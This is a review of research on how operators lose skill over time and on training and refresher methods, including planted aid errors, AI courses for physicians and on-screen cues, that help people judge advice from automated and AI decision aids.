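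If skill in judging an aid's advice fades like the mental tasks in the older review, operators could lose a good deal of it in the first few days, and a refresher interval based on motor skills would be much too long. Nonsense syllables are an extreme case, since nobody has a reason to remember them. Still, Arthur and colleagues found almost the same loss on natural tasks (0.93) as on artificial ones (0.98), so meaningful work may not protect a skill. They left perceptual skill, the ability to tell things apart and classify them by how they look, largely to later research, although it is a large part of what radiologists and radar operators do.

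### From a monthly rate to a refresher interval

The added loss of accuracy is 0.08 SD multiplied by the number of months, which gives 0.24 after three months, 0.48 after six and 0.96 after twelve. The line that Tatel fitted does not start at zero, however:

predicted loss = 0.25 + 0.08 × months

The 0.25 is the loss the line predicts for a gap of zero months, so it can't come from months of forgetting. It may reflect a rapid loss in the first few days, or the need for a few attempts to warm up. Including it makes the half-loss point much earlier. Half of the initial gain of 1.49 is about 0.75, which the full line reaches after a little over six months, close to the published 6.5. At the monthly rate alone, losing that much would take more than nine months.

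At the half-loss point, people are halfway back to being beginners. A training manager needs to know when an operator will fall below the standard the job requires, and that depends on how far above it the operator was at the end of training. The next table applies Tatel's predicted losses, calculated from the unrounded monthly rate, to two imaginary operators who finished training 0.5 SD and 1 SD above the standard.

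| Gap | Added loss | Predicted total loss | Started 0.5 SD above | Started 1 SD above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.02 above | 0.52 above |
| 6 months | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.22 below | 0.28 above |
| 12 months | 0.96 | 1.18 | 0.68 below | 0.18 below |

The operator who started 0.5 SD above the standard reaches it after about three months. A manager who scheduled the refresher at the half-loss point would leave that operator below standard for more than three months. Small margins are probably common, because a course that ends as soon as a trainee passes gives nobody much to spare. The calculation for any other margin is

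months until the standard = (margin − 0.25) / 0.08

On this estimate, an operator with a margin of 0.25 SD or less cannot safely go any time without practice, and may fail the first case after even a short break. If the 0.25 SD is an artefact of the fitted line, the same operator could go about three months without practice.

These are also average losses, and many operators will lose skill faster, so a safe interval has to be shorter than the calculated one. How much shorter depends on how much harm a substandard operator could do. The line is also unreliable for very long gaps. At 18 months it predicts a loss of 1.65 SD, which is more than people gained in training and would leave them worse than beginners.

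### A naval command simulation after eight weeks

Few retention studies have used tasks that resemble supervising automation. *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention* (Sauer, Hockey and Wastell, 2000) examined people handling several tasks at once. *Decay, Transfer, and the Reacquisition of a Complex Skill* (Arthur, Day and colleagues, 2007) used Jane's Fleet Command, a computer simulation of naval warfare that the US Naval Academy has used for training. Players direct ships, aircraft and submarines, watch radar and sonar, and decide what to attack while avoiding friendly and neutral forces.

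The researchers trained 192 people for about 17 hours. One group did its initial training in a week (massed practice) and the other spread the same sessions over two weeks (spaced practice). Everyone then went eight weeks without playing, although some watched short refresher videos, which had no measurable effect on retention. On their return, they played a mission they had practised at the end of training, then a new one.

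The two-week group showed no decay on the familiar mission. The one-week group did significantly worse, even after the researchers adjusted for scores at the end of training. But the schedule explained only about 4% of the variation in scores and made no difference on the new mission. Once practice resumed, the two groups relearned at similar rates, and the two-week group still scored slightly higher at the end.

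Arthur, Day and colleagues suggest that the extra breaks in the two-week schedule acted as short retention intervals, giving trainees practice at recovering what they had forgotten. The study may understate the benefit of spacing because the one-week group also had overnight breaks. But the researchers had to fit the schedules around people's availability and couldn't assign everyone at random.

Earlier evidence on spacing is mixed. Some of the tracking experiments in Gawron's review favoured massed practice on certain measures, and others found no difference. Arthur, Day and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the advantage of spacing was smaller for more complex tasks. They conclude that spacing may not be worth the extra time if a hands-on refresher is likely, and is worth it mainly when people must perform without warning after a long gap. Operators who return from leave straight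 to live cases are in that position.

Scores at the end of training only weakly predicted scores on the same mission eight weeks later. The correlation was 0.27, so training scores explained about 7% of the variation. Adding measures of intelligence, knowledge, personality, motivation and confidence raised that to only 14%. An older review that Gawron quotes called final training performance the primary predictor of retention. The difference may come partly from the scoring, since a single mission can go well or badly by chance. Even so, a good result on qualification day is weak evidence that an operator is still proficient two months later.

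Fleet Command requires players to monitor a changing situation and make decisions under pressure, as a radar operator does. But the experiment didn't test whether players could spot bad advice from an aid, so using its results to predict how well operators retain that ability is again an inference.

### Hand-flying after six months

The unaided skill that operators need when automation fails is easier to study. Wijlens, Zaal and Pool (2020), in *Retention of Manual Control Skills in Multi-Axis Tracking Tasks*, trained 38 novices at Delft University of Technology to control a simulated airliner close to its stall point. The novices used a sidestick to correct errors in roll (the tilt of the wings) and pitch (the angle of the nose) at the same time. Each did 100 training runs of 90 seconds.

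The researchers then divided the participants into three groups with similar performance. They retested one group after six months, another after three and six, and the third after two, four and six. In retention studies, earlier tests often give people practice before later ones. The group retested only at six months shows how well people retain the skill without that extra practice.

The Delft results suggest that control skill fades quickly at first and then more slowly, and that people regain it faster than they first learned it. Tatel reported a straight-line decline, although curves fitted the accuracy data better. He rejected the curves because they implied that skill would improve again at some point during the gap, which makes no sense. If the Delft pattern is typical, a constant monthly rate understates the loss in the early weeks and overstates it later. A first check a few weeks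 after training would then be more useful than the half-loss point suggests.

Continuous control of this kind may also last longest without practice. Gawron describes a 1972 experiment with a simulated spacecraft in which control declined only moderately over the first three months without practice, while performance of procedures had degraded strongly after one month. "Procedures" here means fixed sequences of steps, which is narrower than Tatel and Ackerman's "procedural skill", a term that includes steering. Other studies she reviews support this pattern, but not all. In a 1978 study of a conveyor painting process with 83 steps and 24 settings, people showed no significant loss after 70 days.

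When advisory software fails, a plant operator needs to know the steps for switching to manual operation and then be able to keep the process steady by hand. If the spacecraft results also apply to plants, the operator will forget the steps before losing the skill of manual control.

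## Experiments on training people when to trust an aid

Judging an aid's advice is a different skill from flying a simulated airliner or remembering a checklist, and few researchers have tried to train it directly. Of those who have, some warned people that the aid could fail, some planted errors in the aid's advice so that people would experience failures, and others taught courses on AI or added cues to the screen. The evidence is strongest for planted errors, but researchers have nearly always tested people within hours or days of the training.

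### Two missed alerts in training

AutoCAMS, the life-support simulation that Manzey and colleagues used in Berlin, runs by itself most of the time. Five subsystems keep the cabin's oxygen, pressure, temperature and other values in range until a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve or a failed sensor. An alarm then appears, and the aid shows a diagnosis and a list of actions. The operator controls the faulty subsystem by hand and orders a repair, which takes a minute and works only if the diagnosis is right. As side tasks, the operator also records one value every minute and clicks on a symbol whenever it appears.

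Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, then appears for ten seconds, so researchers can count each person's checks. Clicks between alarms show how much the person relies on the aid to notice faults, and clicks after an alarm show how much they rely on its diagnosis.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who had not followed the instructions. On the first day, the students practised finding and fixing faults themselves. On the second, they learned to use the aid in three 20-minute units containing ten faults. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. The aid then caught all ten faults for the "informed" group but missed two for the "experienced" group. The students had to write down every fault they noticed, and the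 experimenters gave them feedback on their lists after each unit, so everyone in the experienced group learned of the planted misses.

The 100-minute test followed in the same session and contained 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

At the first missed alert, 8 of the 10 people in the informed group (80%) made an omission error, compared with 2 of the 11 in the experienced group (18%). The samples are tiny, but chance would rarely produce so large a gap. The experienced group had also been checking more between alarms, at 19 clicks a minute compared with 14. If the faults were evenly spread, the first missed alert came a little over an hour after training ended.

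By the second missed alert the gap had closed, with 22% of the informed group and 18% of the experienced group making errors. The informed students had apparently learned about as much from one real miss as the others had from two planted ones. Planted misses are still useful because they make the first failure happen in training, where it does no damage. The informed students could catch up quickly because they watched the cabin's values drift out of range, which is much faster feedback than a radiologist gets.

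The planted misses did not reduce the other kind of error, following a wrong diagnosis from the aid. Seventeen of the 23 students (74%) followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, in almost equal proportions in the two groups. Before that, both groups had opened only about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. Students who caught the error had opened 89% of these readings on average, compared with 49% for students who followed it. About a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every relevant reading, the same looking without seeing that Manzey and colleagues later described.

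In Manzey and colleagues' later experiment, 20% of the students who had not seen the aid fail before made the same kind of error, far fewer than the 74% in the earlier experiment. The earlier students had not seen a wrong diagnosis from the aid either, although it had already missed two faults in their test. The later students had checked more, opening 92% of the necessary readings, but it is unclear why they were so much more careful. Because the results differ so much, the error rate from any one of these experiments is a poor guide to what real operators would do, and the comparison between groups is more useful.

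### Wrong diagnoses need their own practice

In an earlier companion experiment in 2006, Manzey, Bahner and Hueper of the Berlin team planted wrong diagnoses in the training instead of missed alerts. According to Bahner and colleagues, students who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly than students who had only been told that the aid could fail, but they checked no more than the others while the aid showed no alarm.

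| Planted in training | Effect on watching between alarms | Effect on checking diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Missed alerts | About a third more checks, and far fewer omission errors at the first miss | None found |
| Wrong diagnoses | None found | More thorough checking |

The students seem to have treated the alarm and the diagnosis as two separate aids, although one program supplied both. Lee and See would call this "specific" trust, and it is sensible, because an aid that misses leaks may still diagnose them well. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, make a similar distinction, linking wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. This suggests that instructors need to plant errors in each function of the aid separately.

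Two experiments of this size can't rule out some carry-over from one function to the other. If nine of the twelve informed students had followed the wrong diagnosis, the difference between the groups would have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level, even in a one-sided test, only if no more than three of the eleven experienced students had done the same. A training effect that cut errors from 75% to 50% would almost certainly have gone unnoticed. The counts of readings are a finer measure and didn't differ either, so a large carry-over is unlikely.

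Other research has found that distrust does spread. Bahner and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray in which it spread between separate functions of a system, and in the "one bad apple" effect it spreads between separate algorithms. Distrust may spread more easily than careful checking, since an operator might feel uneasy about the whole aid but check more carefully only where it has failed before. An instructor who plants only one kind of error is still relying on a carry-over that the Berlin experiments did not find.

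In breast screening, the planted errors would have to include a visible cancer with no mark, a convincing mark on a harmless spot, and an exam score that is much too low. Covering several kinds of error makes a session longer. If errors fall at random in one case in five, split evenly between missed marks and false marks, an operator needs 35 cases for a 95% chance of seeing both kinds, compared with 14 for seeing at least one error. An instructor can avoid the extra cases by choosing where to place the errors. Adding more errors for every function would also shorten the session, but the inflated error rate would teach operators to distrust good advice.

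In another experiment, researchers trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated process control system that could repair its own faults. The automation worked perfectly for some trainees, made wrong diagnoses for others, and missed faults for the rest. A week later, all of them took a three-hour test with both kinds of failure. Those who had trained with missed faults relied far too heavily on the automation when its diagnosis was wrong, much like the experienced group in Berlin. The groups trusted the automation to different degrees after training, but those differences disappeared during the test.

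This suggests that the weakness left by one-sided training can last a week. It is harder to say how much of the benefit lasted, because the researchers did not also test people straight after training. As in Berlin, the trainees could also relearn during the test, so their behaviour at the first failure is more informative than an average over three hours.

### Doctors with twenty hours of AI training

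Few employers will build a simulator for each aid, and many offer a general course on AI instead. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians from several institutions in Pakistan who had taken such a course. Its 20 hours covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

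Each physician had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and the other half to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in.

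| Outcome | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (95% CI 10.0 to 26.6) |

These figures are averages over all six cases, so they understate the loss where the advice was wrong. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where both received sound advice, the physicians given flawed advice on the other three diagnosed about 62% of those correctly, compared with about 90% for the physicians given sound advice.

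Qazi and colleagues conclude that wrong recommendations cause automation bias even in AI-trained physicians. That is probably right, but the gap between the two groups overstates the problem, because the physicians given wrong advice also lacked the help of good advice. If they would have solved 62% of the three cases without AI, that missing help could explain the whole gap, with no over-reliance. A third group working without the AI would have shown how much harm the wrong advice did.

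The trial also cannot show whether the course worked, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or they might have lost 30. A fair test would randomly assign physicians to take the course or not, and then give both groups the same flawed advice. Even after 20 hours of general training, physicians given flawed advice were much less accurate than those given good advice. The course covered much more than catching errors, and a shorter course spent entirely on planted errors might have worked better.

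### Cues at the moment of decision

An on-screen cue appears just before the operator makes a decision, so the operator doesn't have to remember it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such cues, which they call nudges, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. According to a listing with the same title on the clinical trials site DecenTrialz, participants needed at least ten hours of structured training on ChatGPT or a similar model, including practice in writing prompts and evaluating content.

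Half of the physicians saw two cues with the recommendations. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The second was an accuracy rating for the recommendation in the current case, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light. This rating was based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9).

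The interval is wide, so the gain could be anything from trivial to very useful. The 7.6-point gain doesn't show that the cues recovered half of the 14 points lost in the earlier trial, because the cases, the planted errors and the ChatGPT version may all have affected the scores.

Besides reminding operators to think, the traffic light gives them new information about whether the advice is wrong. In terms of the hundred-case example, it can improve an operator's decisions as a more accurate aid would, without making the operator better at judging advice. It may also give a physician who trusts the light a new reason not to check the advice. If the three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light will be green when the advice is wrong. Anyone who plans to use such cues should plant errors in them as well, and test how operators perform after the cues are removed.

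### Manuals, tablets and simulators for drivers

The choice of teaching format has been easier to study in driving, where millions of people use automation with almost no instruction. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, trained 36 middle-aged and older drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, or lane-keeping assistance. Each driver had 30 minutes of training in one of three formats:

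- extracts from car owners' manuals
- a tablet presentation with short guidelines and pictures of situations in which the systems fail
- eight scenarios in a driving simulator

The simulator scenarios resembled planted aid errors. For cruise control, they included a motorcycle that the sensors might not detect, a car cutting in, a car braking hard and a stationary vehicle. For lane keeping, they included fog, a closed lane, a sharp curve and faded markings. If experience always worked better than explanation, the simulator group should have done better.

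The manual, tablet and simulator groups all learned a good deal, and pairwise tests found no significant difference between the tablet and simulator groups on any measure. In the manual group, multiple-choice scores rose by 49 percentage points straight after training and were still 46 points above the starting level at a second test within a week. The tablet group initially gained 18 points more than the manual group, but by the second test the difference was 14 points and no longer significant. On true-or-false questions, the simulator group initially gained 17 points less than the manual group.

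The drivers' good quiz scores a week later may overstate how much they retained. They took the second quiz immediately after a road test of about 37 minutes with the real systems, during which an experimenter sat beside them to answer questions, and the drive may have restored whatever they had forgotten. A quiz before the drive would have measured retention better.

On the road, the tablet group switched on lane keeping 1.40 times as often as the manual group, and cruise control 1.45 times as often. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence of safer and better-informed use, but the count doesn't distinguish drivers who switch a system off before a sharp curve and on again afterwards from drivers who turn it on wherever possible. To measure reliance, they would have needed to record whether drivers took over when the system was about to fail, which is difficult to arrange safely on a public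 highway.

There was no untrained group either, and with twelve people per format the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for the simulator. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison of manuals with multimedia training, which found limited gains in knowledge and almost no change in behaviour. They also cite a study in which training that stressed what a system could do, instead of what it couldn't, made drivers overconfident even though the information was accurate. The content of training may therefore matter as much as its format. A manufacturer's introduction that stresses an AI aid's strengths could leave operators less able to judge when to trust it than a list of its failures would.

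### Making people practise good habits

Training can also target how people gather evidence. In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge ships' movement patterns with the help of a machine-learning aid. Participants first had to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid. Later they could decide how much evidence to collect and when to use the aid.

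When people could choose, they collected less evidence and used the aid less often than the training had required, but they still performed better than they had in trials without the aid. The "(Some)" in the title is a fair qualification, because part of the improvement may have come from having the aid. A comparison with people who had been free to choose from the start would show how much the required practice added. The drop as soon as the requirement ended suggests that operators who learn a checking procedure in a course may follow it perfectly under supervision but cut it short on the next shift.

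### West Point cadets and wrong advice

Soldiers receive more training in decisions under pressure than most people, so comparing cadets with civilians gives indirect evidence on whether that training helps. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After each first answer, an AI or a human analyst usually offered a recommendation, right or wrong at random, and the cadet could switch. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

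Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials with the easier aircraft, including those where the AI was right, compared with 9.0% for the public. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when testing was still under way. That difference hardly affected the matched civilians.

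Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the result, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. People weren't randomly assigned to attend West Point, and the cadets did the task three years later than the public, after chatbots had become common. The cadets also scored higher in the practice round, with 77% correct against the public's 52%. But neither practice scores nor a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI predicted who followed wrong advice, so those advantages don't seem to explain the result. The explanation might instead be the cadets' military training, the way West Point selects them or how seriously they took the task.

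Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of trials, and infer that reducing over-reliance doesn't reduce under-reliance. The 45% figure is doubtful. The 702 civilians each judged five easier aircraft and received AI advice in about four-ninths of those trials, or roughly 1,560 in total. The analysis contains 1,592 civilian trials, so it must include many in which the person's first answer already matched the AI's. Keeping a correct answer that the AI agrees with is not rejecting advice. The result on wrong advice is more convincing, although participants had no opportunity to make omission errors in this task.

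### Can training prevent automation bias?

In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey claim that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. No experiment described here contradicts this if "prevent" means "eliminate". Even in the experienced group in Berlin, 18% missed the first undetected fault. They also say that the bias affects both novices and experts, and that "simple practice" cannot overcome complacency.

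A large reduction in errors would still be useful to training managers, and planted misses cut omission errors at the first miss from 80% to 18%. If the review's claim is that training makes no difference, it is much too pessimistic. It is nearly right about instructions, because all the Berlin students received the same warning and most of those who had only the warning missed the first fault the aid failed to detect.

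The review is also right about expertise. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right rating.

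| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

As in the physician trial, accuracy fell partly because the radiologists did not have a correct suggestion to help them. This probably doesn't explain the whole fall, since even inexperienced radiologists should be able to rate more than a fifth of mammograms correctly on their own. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists scored roughly twice as high as the inexperienced ones, so unaided skill clearly helps. But they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. They had plenty of practice at the task and, in this experiment, had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. People planning refresher training should not assume that senior staff, who are experienced at the task,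 are also experienced at catching the aid's errors.

One set of results does support the pessimists. In another process control experiment, 40 people trained for three hours with automation that was either always reliable or reliable half the time, then worked for two and a half hours with automation that was 100% or 60% reliable. They could choose how much of the work to hand over, and most chose a level that took over most tasks but left them the decisions. The reliability of the automation they trained with had little effect on their performance or complacency in the test. This may mean that general unreliability in training teaches people less than specific, well-explained failures do. It may also mean that people adjust so quickly to the automation they are using that a long test removes the effect of training, as the second missed alert did in Berlin.

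Parasuraman and Manzey attribute complacency to other tasks competing for the operator's attention, which is another reason for caution. A planted error can change what operators believe about the aid, but it doesn't give them more time. The Berlin students had two simple side tasks, while a radiologist at the end of a long list or a radar crew during an attack has far less attention to spare. It is not known whether planted errors would work as well under that load. Instructors could test this by running the same planted cases once at a comfortable pace and once at a realistic one.

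### The missing months

The shortest intervals in these studies were effectively zero, and the longest definite one was a week.

| Study | Training | Time from training to test |
|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | One hour with the aid, including two missed alerts | Same session |
| Process control experiment with 45 people | 3.5 hours, with wrong diagnoses or missed faults for two groups | One week |
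| Qazi and colleagues, 2025 | 20-hour AI course | Unspecified |
| Qazi and colleagues, 2026 | AI course of at least 10 hours, then cues on the screen | Unspecified for the course, none for the cues |
| Zhang and colleagues | 30 minutes | Up to a week |
| Patton and colleagues | Required use of evidence and the aid | Straight afterwards |

The cadets are not in the table because Kahn and colleagues studied them while they were still in training and did not give them a course of their own.

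To test related skills after longer gaps, one group gave people different kinds of process control training and tested them immediately, after two weeks and after six weeks. Drill and practice worked best for diagnosing familiar faults, while training that shifted people's attention between parts of the task and taught them to keep track of the whole system helped with new faults. The result is useful for training unaided skill and, by inference, for preparing people for aid errors, because an updated aid will make errors that nobody has drilled. But the tests measured control and diagnosis, not whether people accepted bad advice.

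Lebiere and colleagues' memory formula gives a rough idea of what a longer gap might do. With decay set at 0.5, a planted error that an operator met an hour ago contributes about 13 times as much to memory as one from a week ago, and about 66 times as much as one from six months ago. The formula exaggerates the practical loss, since people remember a surprising failure better than a routine case and may keep the habit of checking after the memory has faded. Still, an effect measured after an hour is a poor basis for choosing an annual refresher.

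The informed students in Berlin caught up with those who had trained on planted misses after a single missed alert. If operators relearn as quickly after months away, a refresher might need only a few well-chosen errors for each function of the aid, with feedback on each. Operators would have to see those errors before their first real case.

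## Trials of refresher training after a gap

In the training experiments with decision aids, no one had a gap long enough to need a refresher. The closest trials come from process control, where operators may go months without starting up a plant by hand. Researchers trained people, gave some of them a refresher after a gap, and compared them with people who had no refresher. One group at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany ran most of these trials, which followed people for only a few weeks.

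### Four kinds of refresher

The Bochum researchers have tested four formats. The last column of the table gives an invented example of how each might work for a radiologist.

| Format | What the operator does | Why it might work | With a mammography aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Performs the task several times with the manual at hand | Repetition makes the steps more automatic | Reads old exams with the aid, some with planted errors, and sees the answers |
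| Graded demonstration | Performs the task from memory while someone scores it | Recalling a skill makes it easier to recall next time | Reads a scored set without help |
| Written knowledge test | Answers questions about the procedure | Recalling facts makes them easier to recall next time | Lists the kinds of image on which the aid is weak |
| Symbolic rehearsal | Goes through the steps mentally or on paper | Imagining a sequence exercises some of the same memory | Writes out how to check a mark before accepting it |

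The researchers start from a theory that a learned skill stays in memory but becomes harder to retrieve as other memories compete with it. If that is right, a refresher only needs to restore access, which should take much less time than the original training.

In theory, tests seem to be the better refresher. In experiments with texts and word lists, people often remember more after a test than after restudying the material, which psychologists call the testing effect. But someone who can't recall a step during a test may get no further, whereas someone with the manual can look it up.

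The Bochum group first compared the formats in two experiments, each with 68 people who learned to start up a simulated plant. In one, practice and a graded demonstration each preserved the skill, although the demonstration took more mental effort. In the other, a written test and symbolic rehearsal preserved people's knowledge of the procedure, but their skill declined moderately. A plant operator could therefore pass an annual quiz on switching to manual control and still struggle to do it.

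### Three start-up tasks

In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) ran three larger studies with 240 students in total, 80 for each task. They left out 14 students who had not produced enough gas in training.

The students ran a simulated plant that separates waste water into fresh water and gas. To start it, they had to complete 13 steps in order within three or four minutes, such as opening a valve and waiting for a tank to reach 200 litres. They also had to record the level of another tank every 50 seconds. Each study used a different version of the task:

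- In the fixed task, the 13 steps were always the same.
- In the contingent task, students then had to choose between two further sets of steps, depending on the temperature of the heaters.
- In the parallel task, students had to watch a second tank during the start-up and adjust a valve and a heater as its level changed.

Everyone trained for two hours in the first week. A week later, three groups had a refresher of about 30 minutes, and a control group had none. The practice group started the plant four times with the manual. The graded-demonstration group started it once, without the manual, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them. The symbolic-rehearsal group worked on a computer, where they put steps in order, found errors in a sequence and labelled valves, and then marked their own answers.

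In the third week, all four groups started the plant without help. Frank and Kluge scored only the first attempt, so relearning during the test could not hide what people had forgotten. The table shows the average share of possible mistakes each group made and the amount of gas it produced.

| Refresher | Fixed task | Contingent task | Parallel task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 26%, 207 litres | 35%, 106 litres | 35%, 294 litres |
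| Graded demonstration | 39%, 135 litres | 60%, 160 litres | 48%, 159 litres |
| Symbolic rehearsal | 42%, 113 litres | 60%, 0.6 litres | 43%, 157 litres |
| None | 53%, 83 litres | 67%, 19 litres | 64%, 44 litres |

At the end of training, each group made about 20% of the possible mistakes, averaged across the three tasks. Two weeks later the average was 61% with no refresher, 49% after a graded demonstration, 48% after symbolic rehearsal and 32% after practice. Compared with no refresher, half an hour of practice had a large benefit, reducing mistakes by about 1.2 SD on each task.

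Frank and Kluge report effect sizes as partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in scores that group membership explains after allowing for other measured differences. By convention, 0.14 or more is a large effect. The effect on mistakes was between 0.16 and 0.18 on each task. The effect on gas production was 0.13 on the fixed task, 0.18 on the contingent task and 0.35 on the parallel task.

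On the contingent task, the three refresher groups combined did not do significantly better than the control group. Symbolic rehearsal pulled the combined result down, since only one of the 18 students who had rehearsed produced any gas. Students who had done a graded demonstration produced significantly more gas than those who had rehearsed. Judging an aid's advice also depends on conditions that change from case to case, so, by inference, going through a checklist on paper may be poor preparation for it.

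Practice had the clearest advantage over the graded demonstration on the parallel task, where people who practised produced almost twice as much gas. Frank and Kluge suggest that people can learn to divide their attention only by doing both jobs at once. A radar operator who checks an aid's labels while talking to other crew members also has to divide their attention.

### Format or amount of practice?

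The practice group started the plant four times during the refresher, while the graded-demonstration group started it once. The practice group may have done better because it had more repetitions, and four graded demonstrations might have worked just as well. The practice group could also look up forgotten steps in the manual. The failure to find a testing effect is therefore weak evidence against using tests as refreshers.

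Frank and Kluge report that the practice and graded demonstration sessions both lasted about 30 minutes, yet they conclude that the demonstration may be the most worthwhile format because it takes less time. Participants practised four at a time but did the demonstration one at a time with the experimenter. Practice therefore took about 7.5 minutes of staff time per person and the demonstration about 30, although group practice requires more simulators.

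Trainers could combine testing with practice. An operator could try the task from memory, see which parts went wrong, and then practise those. Frank and Kluge recommend research on combined formats but did not test one.

### Refreshers and social stress

An operator restarting a plant after a failure may have managers watching. Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019), in *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, tested whether a refresher helps people remember the procedure in that situation. They trained 76 engineering students on the fixed start-up task. A week later, half practised it four times with the manual available. Everyone took the test two weeks after the original training.

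Just before the test, about half of each group gave a mock job interview and counted backwards in steps of 17 in front of a camera and two unfriendly assessors in white coats. The others did similar tasks without an audience. Levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose only in the students who had faced the assessors.

| Group | Gas produced | Tank levels recorded, out of 3 | Knowledge score, out of 54 |
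|---|---|---|---|
| Refresher, no stress | 257 litres | 3.00 | 28.0 |
| Refresher, stress | 276 litres | 2.42 | 25.2 |
| No refresher, no stress | 127 litres | 2.05 | 26.4 |
| No refresher, stress | 150 litres | 1.55 | 24.7 |

The refresher increased gas production by an average of 128 litres (95% confidence interval 76 to 181; partial eta squared 0.25). It also helped students remember to record the tank level (partial eta squared 0.17). Stress had no significant effect on gas production, but it made students miss more tank readings (partial eta squared 0.07). The refresher did not reduce that effect, although stressed students who had the refresher still recorded more readings than unstressed students who had not.

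For many operators, checking an aid is also a side task they have to remember while doing something else. If the result carries over to them, stress would make them check less even when they could still do the main job well. A refresher might need to include time pressure or an audience, but these students all practised calmly, so the experiment can't show whether practising under stress would help.

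The refresher made no significant difference to knowledge scores, but students took the written test after up to five more start-ups, which may have reminded everyone of the procedure. The groups' gas production no longer differed significantly by the third start-up. A refresher may prevent only a couple of poor attempts at a task that operators can safely repeat, but it matters much more when the first attempt involves a real plant or patient.

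### Apprentices in a virtual chemical plant

*Durch Auffrischung zum Kompetenzerhalt!* (Vogel, Gabriel and Kluge, 2025), a German report on maintaining skills through refresher training, describes research at two chemical companies. At Merck KGaA, second-year apprentices learned to make n-butyllithium in a virtual-reality copy of a real plant. The third of the training's four levels included an overheating container that would explode unless the apprentice acted within two minutes.

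About three and a half weeks later, some of the apprentices repeated the third level as a refresher. After another two and a half weeks, 11 refreshed apprentices and 13 controls did the third and fourth levels again. The refreshed group dealt with the overheating container in 16 seconds on average, compared with 38 for the controls. They finished the whole third level in 606 seconds, compared with 980 for the controls.

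The difference in emergency times is statistically significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.036), which assumes that a refresher can't make people slower. A two-sided test would give about 0.07. The controls' times also varied widely, so a few very slow apprentices may account for much of the gap. The result for the whole level is much stronger (p < 0.001). The refreshed group made fewer errors on that level, 0.27 against 0.92 on average, but the groups did not differ significantly in how much their errors had changed since training, or in their scores on a knowledge test.

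The test used an emergency that the refreshed group had just practised again, which gave them one more practice than the controls. The refresher had no significant effect on the fourth level, which neither group had repeated. The apprentices may have remembered what to do about one container without becoming better at emergencies in general. The trial can't show how they would handle an unfamiliar emergency or a real plant. It also can't show whether virtual reality is better than any other format, because the controls had no refresher.

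### Team training without a control group

The second trial, at the chemical company Covestro, involved 45 people who had taken a course on teamwork and safety six months earlier. The refresher consisted of three 30-minute sessions during shifts. In one, team members drew cards describing common slips and secretly put a black or white stone in a bag to show whether they had made each one. In another, they made decisions for a fictional worker in a story based on a real incident.

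Before and after the sessions, Vogel's team asked the participants how often they used the methods from the course and how they would act in four risky situations. Their average score for the situations was 2.36 out of 4 before and 2.35 after. Scores improved for one of the four situations, but scores on the questionnaires about teamwork skills and use of the methods did not change significantly.

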